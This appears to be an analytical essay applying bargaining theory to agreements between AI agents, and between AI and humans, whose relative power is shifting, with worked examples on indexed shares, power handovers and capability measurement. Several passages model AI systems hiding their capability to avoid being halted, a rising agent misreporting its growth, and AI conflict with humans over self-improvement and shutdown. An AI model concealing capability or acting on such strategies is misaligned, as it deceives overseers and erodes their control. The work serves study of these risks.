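# Bargains between AI agents whose relative power is shifting: indexed shares, escrow, readable source code and merged successors

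## Why a rising agent's promises are not believed

Bargaining theory studies how parties divide things they all want, and why they sometimes fight when a division would have left everyone better off. One cause is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to conflict, but the deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Shifting power is the clearest example. The rising agent, whose chance of winning a conflict will grow, would like to promise that it will keep the terms once it is stronger. The declining agent can foresee that this promise will not bind, so it may start a preventive conflict, attacking now to avoid bargaining from weakness later.

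Political scientists developed this theory for states, and philosophers and AI researchers have since applied it to AI systems, where one party's abilities may grow much faster than any country's army. Four proposals aim to let AI agents strike a deal anyway. An indexed share divides the gains by a formula that follows each agent's capability. Under escrow and staged transfer, the agents give up power or assets in advance or step by step. Readable source code lets each agent check the program that will govern the other's conduct. A merged successor is a new agent that the two build together and hand their resources to, with goals mixed from both. All four have to overcome the same obstacle, whose size depends on a few quantities that a small model can define exactly.

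### The bargaining model of conflict

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational parties ever fight when they know that fighting brings losses. In his model, two sides want to divide a prize. Either can start a fight, which one side wins with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. The winner takes the whole prize, but both sides suffer losses from the fighting.

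His illustration uses two people who can split $100 if they agree on how. Alternatively, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If one of them has a 70 percent chance of winning instead, fighting is worth $50 to the stronger and $10 to the weaker. The range of acceptable splits moves in favour of the stronger person but is still $40 wide. Relative power therefore determines where the range lies, while its width always equals the sum of the two parties' fighting costs. This width is the bargaining surplus, the amount they save together by not fighting.

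The result rests on fairly mild assumptions. There must be one true probability of winning, even if the parties disagree about it, the parties must not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the prize must be divisible. Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even the last two assumptions are unnecessary. If nobody can split the prize, the parties can hold a lottery with the same odds as the fight and avoid the losses from fighting. They don't do this because the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the prize and fight after all.

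On this view, only two obstacles could still make rational parties fight. One is private information. If the two people are each sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. Each also gains by overstating their own strength, so neither can take the other's word about who would win. The other obstacle is the commitment problem. It can arise even when two agents have complete and accurate knowledge of each other's abilities and motives, so better measurement would not be enough to remove it.

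### A deal that fails over two rounds

Suppose two agents have a prize worth 1 to divide in each of two rounds. The declining agent, A, would win a fight with probability 0.8 in round 1 but only 0.2 in round 2. The rising agent, B, would win with probability 0.2 in round 1 and 0.8 in round 2. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 and gives the winner all the remaining prizes. Both agents know this and care about round 2 as much as round 1.

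If they fight in round 1, two prizes are at stake. A expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 and B expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Together they expect 1.8 out of a possible 2, and the 0.2 lost by fighting is the bargaining surplus. A deal that gives A all of the first prize and 0.6 of the second would leave A with 1.6 and B with 0.4, so both prefer it to a fight.

In round 2, A has already taken the first prize and B is the stronger party. B would get 0.4 by keeping the deal and 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it will not settle for 0.4. A can work this out in round 1, so it can count on at most 0.3 of the second prize. That makes its best credible total 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, less than the 1.5 it expects from fighting at once, so A fights.

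| What happens | A's total | B's total | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They fight in round 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Both keep the deal (A takes 1, then 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B breaks the deal and fights in round 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Best credible peace for A (1, then 0.3) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

B's freedom to break its word also hurts B. It ends up with an expected 0.3 when it would gladly have accepted 0.4, and in round 1 it would give up something to be able to bind itself to its promise.

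The 0.3 is also a high estimate of A's second-round share, because it assumes that B gives up that round's entire surplus. In Fearon's version, the rising state demands as much as its rival will accept without fighting, which in the example would leave A with 0.1 in round 2 and 1.1 overall. Fearon notes that the declining side has a commitment problem too, since it would keep more bargaining power if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms. In the example, such a threat could raise A's second-round share from 0.1 to 0.3, but that is not enough. If A demanded 0.6, B would fight, because it would do better by fighting than by giving in.

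Fearon concludes from the model that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked later. In round 2 of the example, A would accept a small share, so there need be no fight. A attacks in round 1 to avoid being left with that share. This holds whether or not B is greedy or hostile, since B's motives never change and A understands them perfectly.

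Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which would have let Russia press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but Fearon judges such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks the fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself. He also points to each side's uncertainty about what the other would do.

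### Powell's condition

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) gives a general answer to how large a shift in power must be before it rules out every deal. Let V be the value of everything still to be divided, now and later. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what each agent can secure for itself from round t onwards without the other's consent, which in the example means by fighting. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that agents put today on a payoff one round later.

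To keep A from fighting in round t, B must offer it at least M_A(t). B can hand over the whole of the current prize, but no more than that. As for later rounds, B can credibly promise only what remains after it has taken M_B(t+1), because once it is stronger it can always get that much by force. A's best credible offer is therefore V − δM_B(t+1). If M_A(t) is larger, A fights. Subtracting M_B(t) from both sides and rearranging turns this into Powell's condition:

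δM_B(t+1) − M_B(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side of the inequality is the shift in power, measured by how much more B will be able to secure next round than it can now, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. Bargaining fails when the shift exceeds the surplus. In the example, δ is 1, the shift is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the surplus is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so bargaining fails.

Powell offers two more ways to read the same inequality. The first is that what A can secure now plus what B can secure next round may exceed the total available. Here they add up to 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2, out of a total of 2. The second is that B may be unable to pay A enough. Here A needs 1.5, but B can pay only 1 today and credibly promise only 0.3 tomorrow. This second reading makes explicit the assumption that B cannot pay more today than today's prize. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting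 Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell compares this limit to a shortage of ready cash and points out that loans or outside help would ease the problem. If B could borrow 0.2 and pass it to A in round 1, A would be indifferent between peace and war.

Peace becomes possible if A's chance of winning falls less or if each side loses more by fighting. If A's chance fell only to 0.4 in round 2, B could secure 0.5 by fighting then, and A could count on 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 from peace, which is just enough for A to accept it. With the original odds, if each side lost 0.2 by fighting instead of 0.1, A's expected payoff from fighting immediately would fall to 1.4, and the most B could credibly offer A for peace would rise to 1.4. Conflict is therefore more likely here when each side loses little by fighting, because avoiding the fight then leaves little surplus to offset a shift in power.

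The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. In a version with many rounds that Powell reviews, patient agents are sure to fight if the change in the odds within a single round exceeds the average share of the benefits that fighting consumes. If that share is a fifth, a rise of 0.6 in one round meets the condition, but the same rise spread evenly over sixty rounds falls far short of it. Agents who renegotiate often are therefore safer than those who renegotiate rarely when power shifts smoothly, but frequent talks don't help against a sudden jump.

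The same 2004 article finds this mechanism in several models that other scholars had built for different purposes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of coups, a rich elite strikes during an economic crisis, when it has little to lose from a coup, because the poor majority cannot commit to keeping taxes low once the crisis has passed. In Fearon's later work on civil war, rebels fight on while the government is weak because they expect it to recover and take back its concessions. A long relationship does not by itself solve this problem. Standard results on repeated games, in which players sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating later, assume that the players face the same game every time, so nothing shifts between rounds and Powell's condition cannot hold.

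Powell also gives the best reasons to doubt that this happens often. His condition guarantees a breakdown when it holds, but a proof about a model cannot show that real shifts in power are large enough to meet it. In 2004 he repeated an earlier judgement that differences in economic growth between states are too small to cause war in this way, though he conceded that nobody can pin down realistic values for such a simple model. He found the strongest direct evidence in legislatures, where a weak party that happens to win a majority gains a great deal of power at once and expects to lose it at the next election. The handbook chapter adds that power is partly a choice, since a side that sees itself falling behind can offset some of the shift by spending more on arms.

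### Why AI agents fit the model

These doubts carry less weight for AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems that have their own goals, reason strategically and hold roughly human-level power. He gives three reasons to expect their power to shift. AI systems improve predictably as developers train them on more data with more computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly. And AI systems increasingly help to improve AI, which could make the growth self-reinforcing. Repeated bargaining can cope with smooth improvement, so most of the danger comes from the other two.

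One weakness of this argument is that a sudden gain on a test is not necessarily a sudden gain in the chance of winning a conflict. Goldstein himself says there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. But the difficulty of measuring power can also add a second cause of conflict. An AI system may have strengths and weaknesses unlike any earlier opponent's, with no record of past conflicts to judge by, and its designers may not know how it reaches its plans. If the parties cannot tell how large the shift in power will be, they may disagree about their odds of winning as well as distrust each other's promises.

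A rising agent also has reason to make its capability harder to measure. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans who can halt the development of an AI and would do so if they knew it was highly capable. If highly capable systems are not too common and hiding is easy enough given the risk of detection, all of them hide their ability, including those that care about humans. Tests then reveal nothing about capability, and concealment is not evidence of bad intent.

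Some of the things that AI agents might bargain over are sources of power, which makes a lasting bargain even harder. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and a switch that lets humans turn it off. A compromise that allows limited self-improvement also allows a limited shift in power. Fearon describes the same difficulty between Finland and the Soviet Union in the winter of 1939. Finland refused to cede a few small islands, partly because the Finns believed that Stalin would use them to press for more. Dividing computing power can also shift the balance, because an agent that receives a larger share in one round may be stronger in the next.

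Goldstein means his analysis to apply whether the AI side is a single powerful system, a swarm of copies or a union of different AIs, because the structure of the game matters more than the make-up of the players. The analysis should therefore also apply when power shifts within a group of cooperating agents. For example, two AI agents may pool their resources against a common rival while one gains computing power faster than the other. Their agreement on how to share the winnings then raises A's question from round 1. States face a similar problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It finds that such a promise is hard to make credible when adversaries are confident that the United States will gain the advantage and would use it. If they are unsure, partial reassurance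 may be enough to keep them from attacking.

Goldstein excludes systems vastly stronger than their opponents from the model, because the losses from conflict shrink as the power gap widens. A party that is certain to win without losses gains nothing by making a deal.

### What a fix has to change

In the example, A needs 1.5 in total and can receive at most 1 in round 1. Any fix that leaves the first-round payment unchanged must therefore ensure that A gets at least 0.5 in round 2, even though B could get 0.7 by fighting then. A must also be able to see in advance that this will happen. There are three ways to meet both conditions.

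A fix can change what the rising agent will want later. B will leave A its 0.5 if B would lose a further 0.2 by breaking the deal, or if B has come to value what A receives. The second condition is demanding. In Mohseni's model, humans let the AI's development continue without a binding promise if the AI cares about them enough, but in his worked example it must care about little else. Humans in that example halted development in more cases when the AI cared moderately about them than when it didn't care, because moderate care improved their terms in the first period and gave them more to lose by moving on.

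A fix can also limit the rising agent's future power. If B's chance of winning in round 2 were 0.6 instead of 0.8, B would expect only 0.5 from fighting, and A could count on the other 0.5. B has reason to accept this limit, since a total of 0.5 is better than the 0.3 it expects from fighting in round 1. Fearon argues that a rising state can likewise gain by limiting or giving away the sources of its new strength, if it has a reliable way to do so.

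Another fix is to remove the later choice altogether. If B cannot reopen the terms, any second-round share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides better off than fighting. States have rarely had the means to bind themselves this way, but software agents might. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists making credible commitments, modeling other agents, and modifying oneself or creating successors among the abilities that machine intelligence may change. The commitment would still have to bind an agent that may by then be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni adds that the two sides must also bargain over the terms of any such commitment, and the result depends on each side's strength at the time, so the declining side does best to settle the terms while it still has bargaining power.

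## Theory: dividing the gains by capability

The most direct response to an agent that is gaining power is to give it a larger share as its power grows. An indexed share does this by formula, much as the satellite organisation Intelsat tied its members' shares to their use of its system. For AI agents, the formula could use test scores, computing power or an estimate of each agent's chance of winning a conflict. The last is the easiest to analyse because the bargaining model already uses it, so we assume for now that both agents know these odds exactly.

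### Three rules in the two-round example

In the example, A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and each side loses 0.1 in a fight. A's expected payoff from fighting immediately is 1.5.

Under pure indexing, each agent's share of a prize equals its current chance of winning. A receives 0.8 in round 1 and 0.2 in round 2, or 1.0 in total. B has promised A so little in round 2 that it has no reason to break the deal, since it gets 0.8 by keeping it and only 0.7 by fighting. But A's total is 0.5 less than it expects from attacking in round 1, so A attacks.

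The agents could instead forecast both chances in round 1 and write fixed shares into the deal. If they give A 0.8 and then 0.2, and the forecast is right, the result is the same as under pure indexing. If they average the two figures and give A half of each prize, A's total on paper is still 1.0, but now B breaks the deal as well, because a fight in round 2 gives it 0.7 instead of 0.5. Fixed shares require no later measurement, but the deal holds only if the forecast is off by no more than what one agent loses in a fight. For example, a second-round share of 0.8 for B holds only if B's real chance turns out to be between 0.7 and 0.9. Above that range B would fight, and below it A would.

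Front-loading means giving the declining agent more in early rounds to make up for what it will lose later. B could give A the whole first prize and then its indexed 0.2, for a total of 1.2. Even the best credible peace is worth only 1.3 to A, which is too little, so A still attacks.

Front-loading does better when the decline is milder. Suppose A's chance of winning falls only to 0.6. Fighting at once is still worth 1.5 to A, because the odds in round 1 have not changed. Pure indexing gives A 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which is still too little. A front-loaded rule that gives A 0.9 and then 0.6 raises the total to 1.5, just enough for A to accept, and a slightly larger first share would make A strictly prefer peace. B gets 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, more than the 0.3 it would get by fighting in round 1. B also keeps the deal in round 2, because its share is 0.4 and a fight would be worth only 0.3.

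### How much decline each rule can absorb

Let A's chance of winning be p1 in round 1 and p2 in round 2, and let each side lose c in a fight. Fighting at once gives A 2p1 − c, and pure indexing gives it p1 + p2. A therefore accepts pure indexing only if

p1 − p2 ≤ c

Pure indexing works only if A's chance falls by no more than A would lose by fighting. In the example that loss is 0.1, so pure indexing fails if A's second-round chance drops below 0.7. Front-loading lowers the limit to 0.5, or to 0.4 if B also gives up the surplus of round 2, and 0.4 is the lowest limit that Powell's condition allows under any rule. The table shows A's total under each version. A needs a total of 1.5.

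| A's chance in round 2 | Pure indexing | Whole first prize, then A's indexed share | Whole first prize, then the most B can credibly leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Front-loading is weak here because A is already so strong. An agent with a 0.8 chance of winning gets 0.8 of the first prize under pure indexing, which leaves only 0.2 to add. If each agent started with a 0.5 chance, they could make a deal even if A would be powerless in round 2. A would take all of the first prize and B all of the second, giving each 1.0 instead of the 0.9 it expects from fighting. So agents that expect their power to diverge have a good reason to bargain while they are still evenly matched.

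That result depends on the first prize being as large as everything after it. When most of the value lies in the future, B has to compensate A over several rounds, which Powell calls a "concession phase", and B is likely to grow strong enough to stop compensating A before that phase ends.

Slower shifts in power are usually safer, but Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and that a shift may lead to war only after some delay.

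A slow shift can do this in a ten-round version of the example. B's chance of winning starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.02 each round, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. What B can secure by force never rises by more than 0.13 from one round to the next, which is less than the surplus of 0.2, so no single step meets Powell's condition. Over the first four steps, however, it rises by 0.28, from 0.40 to 0.68. A expects 9.5 − 0.1 = 9.4 from fighting in round 1. Even if A took the first four prizes whole, B could insist on 0.68 from the remaining six, which would leave A with at most 9.32, so A attacks.

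Pure indexing would give A only 8.6 in this case, although each adjustment looks trivial. The outcome depends on the losses from fighting being small relative to ten prizes. If each side lost 0.15 instead of 0.1, A could be offered enough to stay at peace. But agents that check an indexed deal one round at a time can miss the problem, and Krainin's point about delay means a few peaceful early rounds are weak evidence that the deal will last.

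### Contracts that move only when someone would leave

Pure indexing changes the shares whenever power changes, even if nobody was about to break the deal. Economists who study long-term employment have found a rule under which the terms change less. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) models a firm and a worker who agree on future wages, though either can leave at no cost and use a spot market where the wage varies at random. Only the worker dislikes a fluctuating income. For each spot wage, there is a range of contract wages at which neither side would leave. The best self-enforcing contract keeps the old wage if it falls within the current range, and otherwise changes it by the smallest amount that brings it back inside.

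A general version appears in Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*. Let V and Π be what the worker and the firm expect from the contract from today onwards. Let χ_w and χ_f be what each would get by leaving, and C_w and C_f what leaving would cost them. The contract is self-enforcing if, at every date and whatever has happened so far,

V ≥ χ_w − C_w and Π ≥ χ_f − C_f

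The minimum-change rule follows from the worker's preference for a steady income. Suppose the contract cuts the wage when the firm would have stayed anyway. The firm could instead pay slightly less before the cut and slightly more after it. The worker would accept a little less pay overall in exchange for the steadier income, so the firm's profit would rise without hurting the worker. The original contract was therefore not the best available. By the same reasoning in reverse, the wage rises only when the worker would otherwise leave.

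The rule applies to A and B if "leaving" means fighting. In the mild case, where A's chance falls to 0.6, a fight in round 2 would give A 0.5 and B 0.3, so both stay if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7. A share of 0.8 in round 1 then falls to 0.7, whereas pure indexing would have cut it to 0.6. A's total is 1.5, the same as under the front-loaded rule. In the original example, the second-round range is 0.1 to 0.3, so a share of 0.8 falls to 0.3. A's total is then only 1.1, so it attacks. In Thomas and Worrall's model, too, the contract ends when no terms would keep both sides in. Unlike the worker, A and B don't prefer a steady income, so their only reason to adopt the rule is that it keeps more of the surplus for A.

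Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, studied two agents whose incomes vary at random, so that one does well when the other does badly. They can insure each other by sharing, but neither can commit to share in future. If either refuses, they never share again. An agent with a good income y goes on sharing, and consumes a smaller amount c, only if

u(c) + expected future value of sharing ≥ u(y) + βV_aut

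Here u is the satisfaction from consumption, β is the weight on the next period, and V_aut is the value of living without sharing from then on. The lucky agent gives something up today because it is sure to be the unlucky one later.

How much sharing agents can sustain depends on how patient they are. In one of Kocherlakota's examples, income is 1 or 0 with equal odds, satisfaction is the square root of consumption, and the discount factor β is 0.5. Equal sharing is then worth about 1.41 to the lucky agent, but keeping everything is worth 1.5, so full insurance fails. It works if β is about 0.59 or higher. Kocherlakota also proved that any full-insurance arrangement that both agents prefer to going it alone becomes sustainable once they are patient enough.

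A lasting shift in power removes this motive and makes patience an obstacle to the deal. B does not expect to be weak again, so it will not need A's help and has little to fear if A refuses to cooperate. If payoffs in round 2 count for δ times as much as payoffs in round 1, A attacks in the original example only when δ is above 0.6. When A is less patient, it takes the first prize because the small share that follows matters less to it.

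In Kocherlakota's model, the threat to stop sharing forever is also the harshest punishment available. It may not be believable, because after a breach both agents would gain by starting to share again. Saunders (2007), in *Sharing Risk Efficiently under Suboptimal Punishments for Defection*, therefore considers weaker punishments, which give the agents less reason to share in the first place.

If one side can bind itself, full insurance is always possible in Kocherlakota's setting, provided that the agent still free to leave gets a large enough share. In labour markets, Thomas and Worrall found considerable evidence for the version in which firms can commit and workers can leave. In the case of A and B, B would have to bind itself, but B also has the growing temptation to break its word.

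### Payment schedules that leave no reason to reopen the deal

The game theorist Leon Petrosyan started from coalitions whose members have agreed on a principle for dividing their joint gains, such as splitting the surplus equally. As circumstances change, the same principle may produce a different division, and any member that would gain from the new one has a reason to reopen the deal. Petrosyan's solution is to time the payments so that what each member has yet to receive always equals what the principle would give it if bargaining began again. If φ(t) is a member's due from round t onwards, its payment in round t must be

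φ(t) − δφ(t+1)

Suppose A and B split the surplus equally, and δ is 1. In the original example A is due 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 at the start and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 from round 2 onwards, so the first payment to A must be 1.4. B would have to hand over the whole first prize and borrow another 0.4. In the mild case A is due 0.6 in round 2, so the first payment is exactly 1, which is everything B has.

This method requires that the agents can make payments of any size and that they agree to keep the same principle for dividing the surplus. It needs no minimum level of patience and no punishment beyond the fight that either agent could start anyway. The agreement on a principle looks fragile to the extent that the choice of principle also reflects bargaining power. For example, a stronger B might argue in round 2 that it should get the whole surplus.

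### Measuring capability

Nobody can observe the odds of winning a conflict directly, so a working formula would need a proxy. One candidate is the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

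Suppose two agents with equal horizons divide their gains in proportion to those horizons. If one agent's horizon then grows about tenfold in a year while the other's stays the same, the first agent's share rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the shares don't change. The effect on the deal therefore depends on how much the agents' growth rates differ and how often they update the shares.

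A tenfold horizon may not merit a tenfold share, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. The agents would have to bargain over how to convert scores into shares, and that choice could matter as much as the scores.

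The scores are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was that wide because METR's tasks were becoming too easy to separate the best models. If that model were dividing gains with an agent whose horizon was known to be 12 hours, its proportional share could be from 0.31 to 0.85. In the two-round example, an error of more than 0.1 is enough to start a fight. METR has since added harder tasks, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the human completion times for them are mostly estimates.

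Growth rates seem more reliable than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a large systematic error. The stable doubling times give some support for fixing shares in advance from a forecast, at least for agents that agree on where they start. However, the check did not test whether the people who set the human times for harder tasks were more skilled, which could change the doubling time.

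An index that overstates both agents' capabilities by about the same factor can still give roughly the right shares, so this kind of error matters less for a division than for a forecast. Faisal describes a calculation by the author Ramez Naam, based on internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. At an 80 percent success rate, the real-world task horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. If the two companies divided something in proportion to these horizons, OpenAI's share would be 0.64 using the real-world figures and 0.69 using the chart. This is only an illustration, because the two companies' tasks may not be comparable. The larger risk is an index that favours one agent, for example because it has few tasks that call for judgment and that agent's rival is much better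 at those.

### Who measures, and what the agents would do about it

Each agent has an interest in the result, so an outside examiner is the natural choice. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to the company and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A rising agent could similarly object to a rival's request for proof, since details of how it became capable might help the rival catch up. The rival may then have to accept the examiner's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

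B's incentive to misreport also changes once a deal is made. Before the deal, B benefits if A expects it to grow slowly. Suppose B knows that its chance in round 2 will be 0.5 but persuades A that it will be 0.4. A then accepts 0.9 of the first prize, expecting 0.6 of the second. When the test in round 2 shows B's real strength, A gets only 0.5 of the second prize, for a total of 1.4, and would have done better to fight. B has gained 0.1 by hiding its growth. After the deal, B gets a larger share under the index by showing all its capability, or by exaggerating it. In Mohseni's model, capable systems hide their ability so that they won't be halted. The index removes some of that motive, but only once the first-round terms are settled.

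Examiners have had some success in detecting manipulation. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. METR relied in part on OpenAI's answers to a checklist to confirm that the results were not misleading. This reliance would be awkward in a bargain between rivals, because the party being examined has the most to gain from a wrong answer.

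Even an honestly conducted test can distort what the agents do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies had explicitly targeted these areas, where automatic checks make training easier, and the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work. If a share of the gains depended on such a measure, both agents would have another reason to train for it. In the two-round example, if each agent spent 0.1 on raising its score and the improvements cancelled out, together they would use up the entire surplus that made a deal worthwhile.

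Indexing shares to something useful in a conflict, such as computing power, rewards both agents for building up their strength. If B can do this faster, the deal enlarges the shift in power it was meant to accommodate. A good index would therefore track power closely without rewarding investment in it, but such an index is hard to think of.

### Letting a later test decide

The agents can make a deal without first agreeing on future capability if they let the second-round share depend on the result of a test at that time. Suppose A's chance in round 2 will be either 0.6 or 0.2, but nobody yet knows which. No fixed share works in both cases, because A's share would have to be between 0.5 and 0.7 in the first case and no more than 0.3 in the second. A conditional deal could give A the whole round 1 prize, then 0.7 of the second if its chance is 0.6 and 0.3 if its chance is 0.2. If the two outcomes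 are equally likely, A's expected total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and it accepts.

Disagreement can even help. If A thinks the mild decline is more likely and B expects the severe one, A expects to receive more than 1.5, and B expects to give up less than A expects to receive. The same device gives an agent with a hidden advantage a reason to reveal it, because successfully demonstrating it earns a larger share.

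Some advantages lose their value once the other side knows about them. If B has found a flaw in A's security, merely saying so may lead A to search for it. An examiner could confirm the advantage and keep the details secret, as METR did with much of the evidence from Anthropic, but A would then have to trust the examiner's judgment and its independence from B. A conditional share also cannot give A more than B would leave it in each outcome. If both agents are already certain that A's chance will fall to 0.2, a test provides no new information, and A attacks in round 1.

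## Theory: giving up power, posting a bond and paying in stages

An indexed share is meant to compensate for the shift in power without preventing it. B could instead prevent part of the shift by handing over some of what will make it strong. It could also deposit something valuable that it would lose by breaking the deal. Or the agents could split a large exchange into small steps, so that neither has to trust the other with much at once.

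### Bargaining over power itself

Most bargaining models let the parties divide a prize but not the means of winning it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why a rising state would not give up enough of its future strength to reassure its rival. In his model, two states divide a territory in each of two rounds. They also divide a stock of resources, such as weapons, and each state's share determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. He proved that rational states in this model never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

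The proof needs only one deal that both sides prefer to war. In that deal, the states split today's territory according to today's odds and keep today's division of resources, so the odds never change. In the example, A would get 0.8 of each prize, or 1.6 in total, and B would get 0.4. Each total is 0.1 more than the agent would get by fighting in round 1, and neither agent gains by fighting in round 2.

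B does not have to freeze the balance of power completely. By Powell's condition, leaving A a 0.4 chance of winning in round 2 is just enough if B also gives A as much as it credibly can. If A keeps more power than that, it needs less of the first prize. The table shows the smallest first-round share A would accept, which depends on who gets the round 2 surplus, the 0.2 that the agents save by not fighting.

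| A's chance in round 2 | First-round share A needs if A gets the later surplus | First-round share A needs if B gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | more than the whole prize |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | more than the whole prize |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

B's total is 0.5 in every workable case, so B has no reason here to prefer handing over prizes to handing over power. A stronger B may well claim the whole surplus, so the last column is the relevant one for A. In that case A needs a 0.6 chance instead of 0.4.

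This fix is credible because B acts before its motives change. In round 2, B still takes as much as it can, but that is less than it could have taken without the fix.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Tradable resources are the only source of power, and before the next round of bargaining neither side can rebuild what it gave up. The handover also changes the odds only from the next round onwards. If B delivered early and raised A's chance to 0.9 while round 1 was still open, A could expect 1.7 from attacking at once, compared with 1.5 from peace with a 0.4 chance later. B therefore has to hand over power roughly as its own growth arrives. If it delivers much earlier, A can use the power to attack, and if it waits too long, A can no longer punish it for not delivering.

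### Exceptions to the theorem

Some capabilities come only in large units, such as a state's first nuclear weapon. The rising side may then have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it becomes the vulnerable side. Suppose that round 2 has nine prizes instead of one, and that the odds of winning them depend on who holds a single asset. If B keeps the asset, its chance of winning in round 2 is 0.8. If A gets it, A is certain to win. Fighting in round 1 is worth 7.9 to A and 1.9 to B. If B keeps the asset, A can expect at most 2.9 from peace, so A attacks. If B hands it over, B can expect at most 1.1 from peace, so B would rather fight. If there were only one later prize, they could still make a deal, because A could repay B out of the first prize.

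Differences in patience can also cause a fight when the prize is itself a source of power. Suppose the first prize is computing power. A would have a 0.5 chance in round 2 if it took all of this prize, but only a 0.3 chance if it took nine tenths. If both agents care equally about both rounds, A can take everything and expect up to 1.6, and B still gets at least 0.4. But suppose B cares only about the present. Fighting gives it an expected 0.1 of today's prize, so it will not accept less. A can then have at most 0.9 now and 0.4 later, a total of 1.3, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from attacking. The danger therefore arises when the declining agent is patient and the rising one is impatient. An AI agent that expects its operator to replace it soon might well be impatient. Chadefaux warns that the result is hard to test on states, because nobody can directly observe how much they value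 the future.

Third parties are a more general problem. When B weakens itself to satisfy A, it also weakens itself against everyone else. In the example, B does 0.2 better by weakening itself than by fighting A. But B would fight if being weaker made it do worse against a third agent by more than 0.2, compared with how it could expect to do against that agent after fighting A. Chadefaux proved that war can follow in a simple game with three players, and he expects the problem to grow with the number of rivals. His model leaves out alliances, which could ease the problem or make it worse. AI developers have many competitors, so this exception seems likely to matter for them.

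Finally, a new leadership may value military strength for its own sake and rebuild what its predecessors gave up. Retraining could likewise change what an AI agent values, so even a complete handover now is little evidence of what B will try to acquire if it is later trained differently.

Chadefaux argues that states have often negotiated over power despite these obstacles, for example by limiting their navies. He adds that many dangerous shifts may never appear in the historical record, because states hold back when they expect a hostile response. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since both a treaty and the absence of one can count as evidence for it.

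### Concessions that strengthen the receiver

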